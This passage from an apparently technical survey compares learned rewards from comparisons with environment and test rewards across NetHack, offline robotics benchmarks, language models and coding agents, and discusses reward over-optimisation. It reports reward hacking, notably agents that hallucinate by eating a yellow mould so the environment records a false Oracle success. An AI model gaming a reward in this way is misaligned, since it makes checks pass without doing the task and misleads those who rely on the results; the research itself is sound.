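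Several tests varied the judge's size or instructions. When the task was to reach the third level, agents succeeded more often as the judge grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. The standard instructions contained hints about good play, such as killing monsters and collecting gold. Agents scored well without these hints, but clearly better with them. Instructing the judge to favour gold led agents to collect 106% more of it, and instructing it to favour combat led to 150% more kills.

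The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time, although they almost never left the first level. They had learned to kill a monster called a yellow mould and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating agent sees monsters in other forms, and if it avoided fighting and survived until one looked like the Oracle, the environment recorded a success. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found this trick.

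This counts as a win for the learned reward when scored by environment reward, even though the agent never met the Oracle. In a version of the task where only successes without hallucination counted, the method still worked, but less often. With a reworded prompt that meant nearly the same thing, the agents instead learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle.

### Whether the comparisons were necessary

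Motif's recordings came from agents trained on the score, so its learned reward depended partly on the reward it outperformed. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, object that collecting varied recordings often requires a reward that agents can already learn from. They count a billion additional environment steps, which is the length of only one of the ten recording runs.

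Their own system needs no recordings. A language model with 8 billion parameters labels messages from the agent's play while the agent is training. They tried three ways of turning the labels into a reward, which they added to the environment reward:

- **Lookup:** the language model marks each message as helpful or unhelpful, and the agent earns a reward whenever a message marked helpful appears.
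- **Classifier:** a network learns to predict these marks, so it can also score messages that the language model hasn't seen.
- **Comparisons:** a reward model learns from pairs of messages, as in Motif.

The classifier matched Motif on the score and on reaching the third and fourth levels, but did somewhat worse on finding the Oracle. Agents trained only on the environment reward failed completely on all three sparse tasks. Motif's advantage on sparse tasks therefore doesn't depend on its recordings. Zheng and colleagues judged agents trained without environment reward by their experience, depth, gold and exploration, so they did not retest Motif's most surprising result, that agents trained only on the learned reward can score higher than agents trained on the score itself.

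Comparisons gave no significant gain over marking single messages as helpful or unhelpful. Zheng and colleagues suspect that comparisons would help more in later parts of the game, where the messages are more varied. In the part they tested, the judge only needed to recognise a good event.

These tasks may not require much knowledge either. When Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with newer language models, one with 70 billion parameters did not do significantly better than one with 8 billion on the score or Oracle tasks. They also tested a simpler reward, which measures how closely the words of a message resemble those of a goal description. It nearly matched the language-model methods when it included a bonus for messages that were new in the episode, but failed completely without the bonus. The simpler reward also couldn't distinguish the goal "collect gold but do not kill monsters" from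 its opposite, whereas the language model's labels produced agents that behaved differently for the two goals. It is unclear how much of Motif's advantage came from the language model's knowledge and how much from the bonus.

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, make this approach possible in environments without written messages. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) reports that a reward learned from such a model's comparisons of images worked better than rewards carefully designed by people. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a model instead rated the agent's behaviour on an absolute scale. On two simulated household tasks, picking up an object and putting one down, a reward fitted to these ratings worked better than the sparse reward for success. A method based on comparisons learned almost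 nothing useful on these tasks. The paper attributes the difference to ratings providing more information than comparisons for the same number of questions. As in NetHack, a judge with prior knowledge helped to overcome a sparse reward, but this did not require comparisons.

### Rewards that carry no information

Many studies of comparisons train agents on fixed recordings, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. An agent can learn a great deal from the recordings alone. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how much by training agents on recordings from D4RL, a widely used benchmark, after replacing every reward with zero or with the average reward in the recordings. Both replacements treat all behaviour as equally good. Some of the scores, each an average of three runs, were as follows.

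| Recordings | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Cheetah, medium skill | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| Cheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| U-shaped maze | 104 | 57 | 55 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 |
| Merging traffic | 160 | 85 | 86 |

Removing the reward made a substantial difference on only 5 of 17 sets of recordings, mostly those of random behaviour or of movement towards many different goals. When all the recordings show a skilled player, the agent can simply imitate them. Shin and colleagues prove that the algorithm they used does this if every reward is zero.

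Agents trained with meaningless rewards sometimes do better than both the recorded behaviour and a direct imitation of it, so imitation isn't the whole explanation. To find out why, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms and three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On some recordings of the Hopper robot, agents trained with these rewards outperformed agents trained with the true one.

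Their explanation has two parts. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, which means they assign low value to anything the recordings don't cover. And recordings of Hopper stop when the robot falls, so the longest ones show a robot that stayed up and kept moving. A pessimistic agent tries to remain in situations where the recordings continue, which for Hopper means staying upright, whatever the reward. Similarly, if every recorded attempt in the corridor went right at every step, a pessimistic agent would avoid left moves because it had no data on them, and would solve the task even if the reward favoured going left.

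Li and colleagues prove that this works when every policy that stays within the recordings is nearly optimal. It stops working when the recordings are more varied or when their length is uninformative. For example, all the Cheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, and agents with wrong rewards usually did no better than imitation there.

These results make it hard to use such benchmarks to show that comparisons help. If an agent scores about the same with a learned reward, the true reward and no reward, its score provides no evidence about the learned reward. Even a win over the true reward is weak evidence, because random and reversed rewards sometimes win too. In Shin and colleagues' own results, a reward learned from simulated comparisons reached 176% of the true reward's performance on the expert Cheetah recordings. This result is suspicious because the agent with the true reward scored only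 468 there, against 4,096 with medium-skill recordings, so the algorithm had clearly failed to use the expert recordings.

The same doubt applies to the agents in the previous section that learned to walk and run from D4RL recordings. They scored almost the same with simulated and human comparisons, but this may be partly because both groups learned from the same recordings. Training an agent with zero reward would show how much of the agreement comes from the recordings.

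Li and colleagues recommend testing every offline algorithm with wrong rewards as well as the true one, and propose a number for how much the recordings help:

bias = J* / (J* − J_wrong)

J* is the best achievable return, and J_wrong is the lowest return among the agents with the three wrong rewards. If J* is 100 and J_wrong is 90, the bias is 10, and a better reward can raise the return only slightly. If J_wrong is 20, the bias is 1.25, and the choice of reward matters. If J_wrong equals J*, the bias is infinite.

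These controls concern recorded data. An agent that learns by acting, as in Motif or the 2017 experiments, is much less protected from a bad reward because it can reach situations that a recording would never include.

### Labels from a dense reward and labels from success alone

A simulated judge can use much more information than a sparse reward gives an agent. Suppose the agent in the corridor earns 1 for reaching the end, while a program compares pairs of attempts by their total on a second reward, which depends on position. The program will label the attempt that got further as better, as a person would. An agent that learns from these labels will probably beat one trained on the sparse reward, but it has indirect access to a better reward. Training on the second reward directly might work just as well.

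This matters because robotics studies often compute their labels from a dense reward. Shin and colleagues did so, as did Zhou and Biyik (2026) in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Zhou and Biyik fitted reward models to 68 comparisons of 50-step segments and used them to train agents on 12 sets of D4RL recordings. They also trained agents on the true reward and on zero reward, as Shin and colleagues had recommended. Agents with learned rewards did as well overall as those with the true reward or slightly worse, so learning from comparisons brought no advantage over using the dense reward directly.

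The five methods tested for fitting the reward model differed markedly in how well they predicted the judge's answers, but they led to similar policies. The recordings may have mattered more than the quality of the reward, although agents given zero reward still did worst on most tasks.

Zhou and Biyik then tried labels that depend only on success or failure, which are often the only labels available for real robot data. They used recordings of robot arms doing tasks such as moving a mushroom from a bowl to a table. Each comparison paired a successful attempt with a failed one and marked the success as better.

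First, the judge could no longer compare short segments, because a success label applies to a whole attempt. Each attempt lasted 100 steps, and the reward model had to learn which of them mattered for success.

The comparisons also required successes, because two failures can't be ranked by outcome. A hundred attempts with 5 successes provide 475 usable pairs, while a hundred failures provide none. Zhou and Biyik found only three usable tasks, because many of the recorded ones had too few attempts or far too many failures. An agent learning one of the excluded tasks from scratch would have got as little help from these comparisons as from the sparse reward.

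Finally, the reward model could learn any feature that distinguished successes from failures, even one that didn't cause the outcome. Its inputs were the position and rotation of the arm's tip and whether the gripper was open. Without the mushroom's position, it could learn which arm movements tend to go with success but could not detect whether the mushroom had reached the table.

On these three tasks, the reward models from Zhou and Biyik's method and one rival method predicted unseen labels best. Zhou and Biyik did not train a policy on these reward models, so the experiment shows that a reward model can learn from success labels, but not that an agent would learn faster from the reward model than from the success signal itself.

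### What better exploration adds

Exploration can change the results of learning from comparisons even if the judge stays the same. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or hammering a nail. A simulated judge made the comparisons. Their agent learns several models of the reward, of the environment's behaviour and of long-term value. It plans with these models and favours plans on which they disagree, because trying those plans is informative. It also asks the judge to compare pairs of segments that seem both promising and uncertain.

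The researchers measured the success rate averaged over a million steps of training, so faster learning gives a higher figure. The full system averaged 76.1%, compared with 62.6% for a version that planned with the same kinds of model but ignored uncertainty. A version that used uncertainty in planning but chose its questions in the ordinary way averaged 69.3%. About half of the gain therefore came from exploring better and half from asking better questions. The gain was largest on some of the harder tasks. Success at opening a drawer rose from 43.7% to 77.7%, while success at unlocking a door hardly changed.

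None of the agents in the main comparison trained on the environment reward, so these results can't show whether comparisons beat it. Nabail and colleagues built their system on TD-MPC2, which normally learns from environment reward, so TD-MPC2 with the same exploration would have been a suitable baseline. The 13.5-point difference shows that an agent learning from comparisons with this kind of exploration could do much better than one learning from environment reward without it, for reasons unrelated to comparisons. The 2017 Enduro result has a similar weakness, since an algorithm that explored better could learn the game from its score.

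### What a fair test would compare

One could distinguish between these explanations by training the same agent on several rewards, with the same exploration method and number of environment steps.

| Reward used for training | What the agent's result would show |
|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | How much the agent learns from the recordings or from exploration alone |
| Environment reward | How well the ordinary method works |
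| Reward model fitted to comparisons computed from the environment reward | Whether the form of a learned reward helps, without additional knowledge |
| Reward model fitted to comparisons by a knowledgeable judge | How much the judge's knowledge adds |
| Hand-shaped reward, written by someone with the same knowledge | Whether comparisons are a good way to supply that knowledge |

If the reward model starts from a pretrained network, the agent trained on the environment reward should have access to the same network, for example as part of its policy. Otherwise the test again fails to separate the effect of comparisons from the effect of prior knowledge.

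The test should also count the time and computing needed for labels, because an agent trained on the environment reward could use the same resources for more practice. Nabail and colleagues used between 500 and 10,000 comparisons per task. A person would need more than 13 hours to label 10,000 comparisons at the rate of 750 an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed. Labels from a language model take computing time instead. Zheng and colleagues estimate that labelling Motif's recordings can take several days of processor time before training begins, and their own system uses a separate machine to run the judge.

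Shin and colleagues' experiments on the medium maze come close to this design. The agents learned from the same recordings, so none had an advantage in exploration. They scored 35 with zero reward and 135 with the true reward. With fifteen simulated comparisons they scored about 122, and with comparisons by six volunteers, who answered 100 questions each, they scored 123. Comparisons were thus an efficient way to convey the task, but they didn't beat the true reward, and the volunteers' comparisons worked no better than the simulated ones. The true reward already depended on the distance to the goal, so it was as good as a hand-shaped reward and people could add little to it.

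The maze experiment doesn't test an agent that has to explore under a sparse reward, where comparisons should help most. *CoRe* (2026) has suitable baselines for that case, including a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the benchmark's dense reward, and reward code written by a language model. The code is a useful baseline because it draws on a language model's knowledge without any comparisons. But the judge in *CoRe* is a pretrained model, so beating the sparse reward would not show that comparisons help by themselves. Showing that would require labels that come from the sparse reward alone. Ibarz and colleagues ran such a test on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and their agents made no progress without demonstrations.

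## Experiments and training reports from language models and coding agents

An experiment in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the fair test described above. The researchers trained some copies of a language model on a known score, and others on reward models fitted to comparisons that a program computed from that score. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on a reward model raised the known score faster than training on the score itself. The comparisons contained no information beyond the score, so extra information can't explain the faster improvement.

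### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues explain the lead by reward variance, which measures how far a reward separates the responses that the current policy is likely to produce. For a prompt x, draw two responses y and y′ from the policy. Then

reward variance = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

where E is the average over many such draws. A response that the policy almost never produces hardly affects this average unless its reward is enormous.

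Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of pairs of responses that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If a reward model scores three responses 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in the right order, it is perfectly accurate on them, but the variance of its scores is close to zero.

For an untrained agent in the corridor, the environment reward has a variance of about 0.001. A reward equal to a tenth of the final position also runs from 0 to 1, but its variance is 0.036, about 37 times as high.

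Razin and colleagues prove that low variance forces slow learning. Suppose a policy gradient method trains a language model, and V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start. The training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is then at least of the order of

V^(−1/3)

Dividing the variance by 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold, and the 37-fold difference in variance in the corridor corresponds to a 3.3-fold difference in minimum time. The bound applies to any reward, including the training reward and the true reward.

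A policy gradient makes responses with above-average reward more likely and those with below-average reward less likely. If all the likely responses get nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero. Earlier work had established this but left open whether a small gradient could grow quickly once training began. Razin and colleagues show that it can't, because the higher derivatives of the training objective are also small.

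A second theorem shows that a more accurate reward does not always make a policy learn faster. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward from which it learns arbitrarily slowly, because the reward gives almost equal values to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. Another reward ranks nearly every pair of responses wrongly but gives one good response a much higher value than all the others, and the policy quickly learns to produce that response. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for each possible response, which no real language model has.

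"Quickly" here means only that the time is at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability that the starting policy produces the good response. In the corridor, the environment reward already singles out the one successful sequence, but p is only 1 in 1,024.

### A reward model that teaches faster than the truth

Razin and colleagues treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small language model that had first been trained to imitate good responses. They used 80% of a standard set of prompts to fit five reward models, which differed in how many of their training comparisons involved the policy's own responses. They also made a version of the true reward with the same rankings but smaller gaps between scores. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they trained the policy on each for six passes through the remaining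 prompts, with three runs per reward.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, all comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Reward model, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True score | 0.256 | 100% |
| True score, flattened | 0.111 | 100% |

The policy improved much more slowly when trained on the flattened score than on less accurate reward models. After one pass, improvement in the true score had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations cover only six rewards, the five reward models and the flattened score. The flattened score was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, which pulls the correlation for accuracy down.

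The reward model with the highest variance misranked a third of the pairs, yet early in training this kind of reward improved the policy more than the true score did. That lead disappeared with longer training, as the true score of a policy trained on a reward model levels off sooner and may then fall, which is called over-optimisation.

This is the best evidence so far that the form of a learned reward can help. The reward models started from the same language model as the policy, so they had no advantage in prior knowledge. But they had extra labels, because the program had applied the true score to many responses before the policy's training began. The comparison by passes doesn't count those labels.

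However, the experiment does not test the popular explanation. ArmoRM gives a graded score, so almost any two responses get at least slightly different scores. The true score had low variance because the policy's typical responses were similar in quality. With a sparse reward, variance is low because nearly all responses fail, and a simulated judge can't rank failures.

Comparisons probably raised the variance because they don't record how much better one response is than the other. Two responses with almost equal true scores get the same "better" and "worse" labels as two that are far apart, so fitting the labels pushes the reward model's scores for them apart. Losing this information also hurt the agent in Seaquest. If this explanation is right, widening the gaps in the true score might give the same early speed without the errors. Multiplying the true score by about 1.6 would give it the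 variance of the best reward model, but the experiment did not test this.

High reward variance isn't enough either. Razin and colleagues also trained several language models with four publicly available reward models. One reward model had the highest variance for every language model, and its own score rose the most in training, but it was inaccurate and the true score did not rise to match. The best reward model also differed between language models, since a reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses and nearly equal scores to another's. For the same reason, a reward model can stop being useful as the policy changes.

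### Adding a learned score to test results

Coding agents usually face a sparse reward. The agent receives a bug report and a code repository, spends dozens of steps reading and editing files, and submits a patch. It earns a reward only if the patch passes the tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 such tasks from real software projects.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model to score whole coding trajectories without running any tests. Their model reads everything the agent did, along with the final patch, and answers whether the agent resolved the issue. The score is the probability it gives to "yes" as against "no":

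score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The reward model learned from about 100,000 trajectories, mostly produced by stronger coding models. Each trajectory was labeled resolved or unresolved by running the tests, so the training used no comparisons or human judgments.

The researchers then trained a coding agent on a mixture of the two signals.

| Result of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| The patch passes the tests | 1 + score |
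| The agent finishes, but the patch fails | score |
| The agent doesn't finish | score − 0.5 |

Because the score lies between 0 and 1, a failed attempt can never earn a higher reward than a successful one. The score only ranks attempts within each group.

The agent trained on this mixture solved 54.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained on test results alone. An agent trained only on the reward model improved faster at first but did less well later, much like the policies that Razin and colleagues trained on reward models. The success rates on four other benchmarks were as follows.

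| Benchmark | Tests only | Reward model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 20.0% | 20.4% | 22.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 33.3% | 33.0% | 35.7% |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 18.5% | 18.8% | 20.0% |
| Terminal Bench | 30.0% | 31.3% | 32.5% |

A three-point gain on SWE-bench Verified amounts to 15 tasks. The mixture also did best on all four other benchmarks, so the gain is unlikely to come from luck in the choice of tasks. But all these figures come from the same trained agents, and Shum and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so luck in training could still explain part of the gain.

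### Where the gain could come from

Even if the reward model learned only from test results, it could add information beyond the agent's own test results without violating the data-processing inequality, because its labels came from tests of other attempts. Those attempts spanned about 170 repositories, and many were by much stronger models. The reward model could learn from them what a good fix looks like and pass some of that on to the agent. It may even have learned from successful attempts at the same tasks, because both sets of training data drew on the same two public collections.

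Prior knowledge is a less likely source, because the reward model and the agent both started from the pretrained model Qwen3-30B-A3B, although the agent had some further training first.

Another possible source is error in the tests. Some tests are so specific that they reject correct patches, and some have little to do with the reported bug. A model that has learned from many repositories may give a good patch a high score even when the patch fails its test. Under the mixed reward, that patch can't score higher than one that passes, but it can score higher than other patches that fail.

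The score also provides a signal when every attempt fails. Like many systems for training language models, this one samples a group of attempts at the same task, here 16, and gives each an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all 16 attempts fail and the reward is 0 for each, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. With the score added, some failures count as better than others. Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation, a tiny difference in score can affect training as much as a large one, even if the score is wrong. For example, if fifteen failures score 0.02 and the sixteenth scores 0.05, training reinforces the sixteenth exactly as strongly as it would reinforce a single success among fifteen failures. Shum and colleagues had removed the hardest problems from the training data, which made groups in which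 every attempt failed rarer.

Part of the gain may not come from the reward model. The mixed reward includes a penalty for not finishing, while the paper describes the test-based reward as 0 or 1. A test-based reward with the same penalty would have been a better baseline. It would also help to test an agent that first imitates the successful trajectories in the reward model's training data, since imitation is another way to use the same information.

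### Picking the best attempt and teaching an agent

Reward models can also be used to choose the best of several finished attempts. Shum and colleagues found that two models about equally good at this had very different effects as rewards in training, although they had expected a model that was good for one use to be good for the other. They trained the two early models, A and B, on 20,000 trajectories each. Choosing among attempts with A raised the success rate by 4.7 points, and with B by 4.5. The agent trained on A improved smoothly, while training on B became unstable and collapsed.

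A reward model only has to score a good attempt highest to choose well. Suppose three of eight attempts succeed, and the model gives one success 0.99 and the other seven attempts random scores below that. It will always choose a success, but training on all eight scores will reinforce some failures and discourage some successes.

Shum and colleagues measured this difference with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, so B misranked roughly 10 more of every 100 such pairs. Even the final reward model misranked about 22% of pairs on attempts by one coding model. In the mixed reward, the tests correct these errors when the two attempts get different test results.

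A was also about three times better calibrated, meaning its scores were closer to the actual frequency of success. Shum and colleagues argue that training on a perfectly calibrated score is equivalent, on average, to training on true correctness, but this can't be right in general. If half of all attempts succeed, a model that gives every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but an agent can't learn anything from those scores. Poor calibration isn't always harmful either. If a model overrates all attempts at a task by the same amount, subtracting the group average removes the error.

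How well each model ranks attempts at the same task therefore explains the difference better than calibration does. The published AUC doesn't quite measure this, because it pools attempts at all 500 tasks, and a model can raise it by recognising which tasks are easy. The two models also differed in their training data. A learned from several sources and from attempts by several coding models, with two successes for every failure. B learned from a single source and only from attempts by a different coding model, with four failures for every success. B may have done badly in training because the agent's attempts were unlike any it had learned from.

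### Which rewards developers choose

Developers rarely publish controlled comparisons of rewards, but some explain their choices. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA trained a 30-billion-parameter language model in stages, with a different reward for each kind of task.

| Task | Reward | Reason or purpose given |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions, such as a word limit | Program that checks the response | A reward model would add computing cost, and a later stage restores agreement with human preferences |
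| Creative writing and open-ended help | Model trained on human preferences, comparing pairs of responses | These tasks have no checkable answer |
| Competitive programming | 1 for passing the tests, 0 otherwise | A strict reward is harder to exploit |
| Bug fixes without a working test environment | Score from another language model | Most of these tasks can't run tests |
| Bug fixes with a working test environment | Test results | Tests directly reflect whether the code works |

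The choice depends mainly on whether a reliable check exists. For competitive programming, the developers removed every problem that another model solved in all eight of its attempts, and used only the tests as the reward for the rest. Reward is sparse on the hardest of these problems, so they sampled 16 attempts per problem and allowed very long answers. For bug fixes with tests, they sampled 64 attempts per task and discarded 90% of the tasks that an earlier version of the model never solved. At a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 15% with 16 attempts and 47% with 64.

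One company's report is limited evidence about developers in general, but *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found a similar pattern. When code can run, most systems for writing, translating or repairing it use compilation and tests as the main reward, and learned preferences usually have a supporting role. For example, one system rewards good reasoning only if the resulting code passes its tests. In code completion, where the output is often a fragment that can't run, systems rely on similarity to existing code or on preferences learned from it.

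Developers have also found ways to make test rewards less sparse with fewer resources. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate successful attempts by stronger models, using only tasks that those models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Imitation raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 6.2% to 57.8%. When reinforcement learning began, the average training reward was about 0.35, so rewards were no longer sparse. Training on test results then raised the success rate to 61.4%.

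Song and colleagues also found that some of the zero rewards were wrong. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of attempts ran out of time, steps or tokens before the agent submitted a patch, so they received no reward. When the researchers tested the unfinished work, 24.3% of these attempts had solved the task. This means about 5% of all attempts succeeded but received zero reward. Often the agent had fixed the bug but kept writing and running tests, because it was unsure of its solution or had made its own tests too strict.

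The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. Another team had recommended leaving unfinished attempts out of the updates, but doing so didn't prevent this. The solution was to submit the agent's current patch automatically when it ran out of time, and to give half the normal reward if the patch passed. A person watching such an attempt could also have seen that the bug was fixed, but the existing tests could show this without a judge.

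Reports like these can't show whether comparisons would have worked better. Developers use tests where tests are reliable and reward models where there are no reliable tests, so the two are rarely used on the same task. Results from different reports can't settle the question either, because the agents differ in more than their rewards. The SWE-Master agent, trained on tests alone, solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified, and the agent trained on tests plus a learned score solved 54.8%, but the two had different base models, training data and tools. A developer may also prefer tests because they take few resources to run or are hard to exploit, even if an agent would learn faster from a learned reward.

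### Scoring steps when every attempt fails

Several recent methods give partial credit by scoring individual steps, usually without comparisons. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) starts from groups in which every attempt fails. A model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 82.9% in a harder set. After one pass of training on correct answers, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

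Agrawal and colleagues' method uses the checked answer whenever some attempts in a group succeed and others fail. It uses a process reward model, a network trained to score each step of a solution, only when all the attempts fail. They report that this raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The process reward model had 7 billion parameters and specialised in mathematics, so it probably gave the smaller model knowledge that it lacked.

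The method depends on step scores for the hardest prompts, where they are least reliable. The scores agreed reasonably well with correctness on one set of standard problems, but many correct solutions in the harder set got low scores. The formula for sharing credit also favors early steps, because it gives each step the sum of its own score and all later scores, then compares that sum with the group's average. If every solution has ten steps and every step scores 0.8, the first step receives 8 and the last receives 0.8, so training reinforces the early steps and discourages the late ones, although all are equally good. Longer solutions also get larger sums, much as a constant bonus on every step rewards an agent for prolonging an attempt.

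Agents that take actions in an environment often have even fewer successes early on. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled a small language model's attempts at several long tasks, and 96.5% of them failed. Human annotators and a language model examined the failures and found that 72.2% of the actions contained something useful for training, such as a valid operation or measurable progress.

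Zhang and colleagues score each action with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model writes for each type of task before training. An action earns credit for revealing relevant information or completing a required operation, and loses credit if it is invalid. The agent could collect this credit repeatedly, so a second reward counts each criterion only the first time an action meets it. The method adds both rewards to the final result of the attempt.

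With a 7-billion-parameter model, scores on a simulated shopping task were 6.0% to 12.6% higher than with competing methods. Results in a simulated household were less clear. A 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 73.9% of cleaning tasks when trained on outcomes with a standard method, and on 92.5% with the rubric. But another method, GiGPO, reached 94.8% without a rubric, by comparing the results of different actions taken from the same situation. On tasks that involved picking up an object, the model succeeded 82.9% of the time with the standard method, 95.9% with the rubric and 94.4% with GiGPO. On these tasks, better use of the outcome reward helped about as much as the rubric's additional knowledge.

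Yang and colleagues used even finer scores, with a teacher model rating every token that the student model produced. The reward for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. On a benchmark of difficult requests, this raised the student's score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 training steps, while the model trained on human preferences reached 80.7 after 160. The researchers attribute the speed to the signal for every token. But one of the teachers had already been trained on human preferences, and the 52 steps don't include that training. As in the grid-world experiment by Knox and colleagues, a judge that has already learned the task can teach it quickly by rating each decision.

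### When a rubric replaces the tests

Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, went further and removed the outcome reward. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes everyday tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. For each task, the agent made six attempts. A stronger language model, GPT-5.4, read them and wrote criteria for that task, then marked each attempt as passing or failing each criterion. If an attempt passes p criteria and fails f, its reward is

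(p − f) / (p + f)

The judge also identified the steps responsible for each mark. The system used these judgments to divide credit within an attempt, so training reinforced the good steps of a good attempt more strongly than its mistakes.

The system discarded any criterion that all six attempts passed, so the attempts' rewards continued to differ as the agent improved. With a fixed rubric, the agent soon passed about 95% of the criteria, and its attempts received nearly the same reward.

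The table gives the success rates for the main reward settings. The harder tasks include apps that the agent had not used in training.

| Training reward | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 49.7% |
| Unit tests | 80.0% | 59.9% |
| Fixed rubric, no credit for steps, GPT-5.4 as judge | 81.1% | 60.5% |
| New rubrics with credit for steps, agent's own model as judge | 81.1% | 61.0% |
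| New rubrics with credit for steps, GPT-5.4 as judge | 85.3% | 61.5% |

Training on random rewards reached 74.0% on the standard tasks, so some of the improvement over the untrained model did not depend on a meaningful reward. The full method beat training with unit tests by 5.3 points on the standard tasks and 1.6 points on the harder ones. Sparse reward is unlikely to explain this advantage, since the untrained model already solved more than two thirds of the standard tasks.

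The judge's knowledge explains more of the lead. When the agent's own model replaced GPT-5.4 as judge, the lead on the standard tasks shrank from 5.3 points to 1.1. The weaker judge was too lenient; in a separate check, it passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed. On the harder tasks, the choice of judge made little difference. Gandhi and colleagues did not repeat the training runs, so a lead of one point may be due to chance.

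Using GPT-5.4 as the judge cost $1,607 for 100 training steps, compared with $316 for using the agent's own model. The unit tests needed no judge, but Gandhi and colleagues designed their method for work such as customer support, where there are no unit tests.

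## Experiments on prolonged training and mistaken judgements

Razin and colleagues trained some policies on a reward model and others on the true score. The policies trained on the reward model stayed ahead for only a couple of passes through the prompts, so whether a learned reward beats the environment reward can depend on when training stops.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Measuring over-optimisation requires many true scores, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher true score as better. They fitted much smaller reward models to 90,000 of these comparisons, trained a language model against each, and tracked the true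 score throughout training.

They measured how far training had moved the policy by its KL divergence from the starting policy:

KL = E[ln(π(y) / π₀(y))]

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained policy produces response y, π₀(y) is that probability for the starting policy, and E is the average over responses from the trained policy. The divergence is zero if the policies are identical. In the corridor, an untrained agent produces the winning sequence once in 1,024 attempts on average, so a policy that always produces it has a divergence of ln 1,024, or about 6.9.

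With d as the square root of the divergence, this formula fitted the results of reinforcement learning:

true score = d(α − β ln d)

The starting policy scores zero. α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement fades. In these experiments the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d is a rough measure of training time.

For example, let α = 0.6 and β = 0.2. The true score stops rising when α − β − β ln d = 0, which gives d = e², or about 7.4. It returns to its starting level when ln d = 3, or d ≈ 20. For comparison, suppose a correct but slow reward adds 0.1 for every unit of d.

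| d | True score, learned reward | True score, slow but correct reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 0.30 |
| 7.4 | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| 12.2 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 20.1 | 0 | 2.01 |

Stopping the experiment at d = 3 would suggest that the learned reward was almost four times as good as the correct one, while stopping at d = 20 would suggest that it had taught the agent nothing. Even if training on the learned reward stops at its peak score, training on the correct reward passes that score at d ≈ 14.8. A real agent's score would eventually level off under the correct reward, but further training on that reward wouldn't push it back down.

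Larger reward models had a lower β, while α hardly changed. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 is enough to move the peak from 7.4 to 20 and double its height. A larger policy started out better and gained less than a smaller one, but the true scores of both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

Later work found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 formula fits these methods well, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for the true score.

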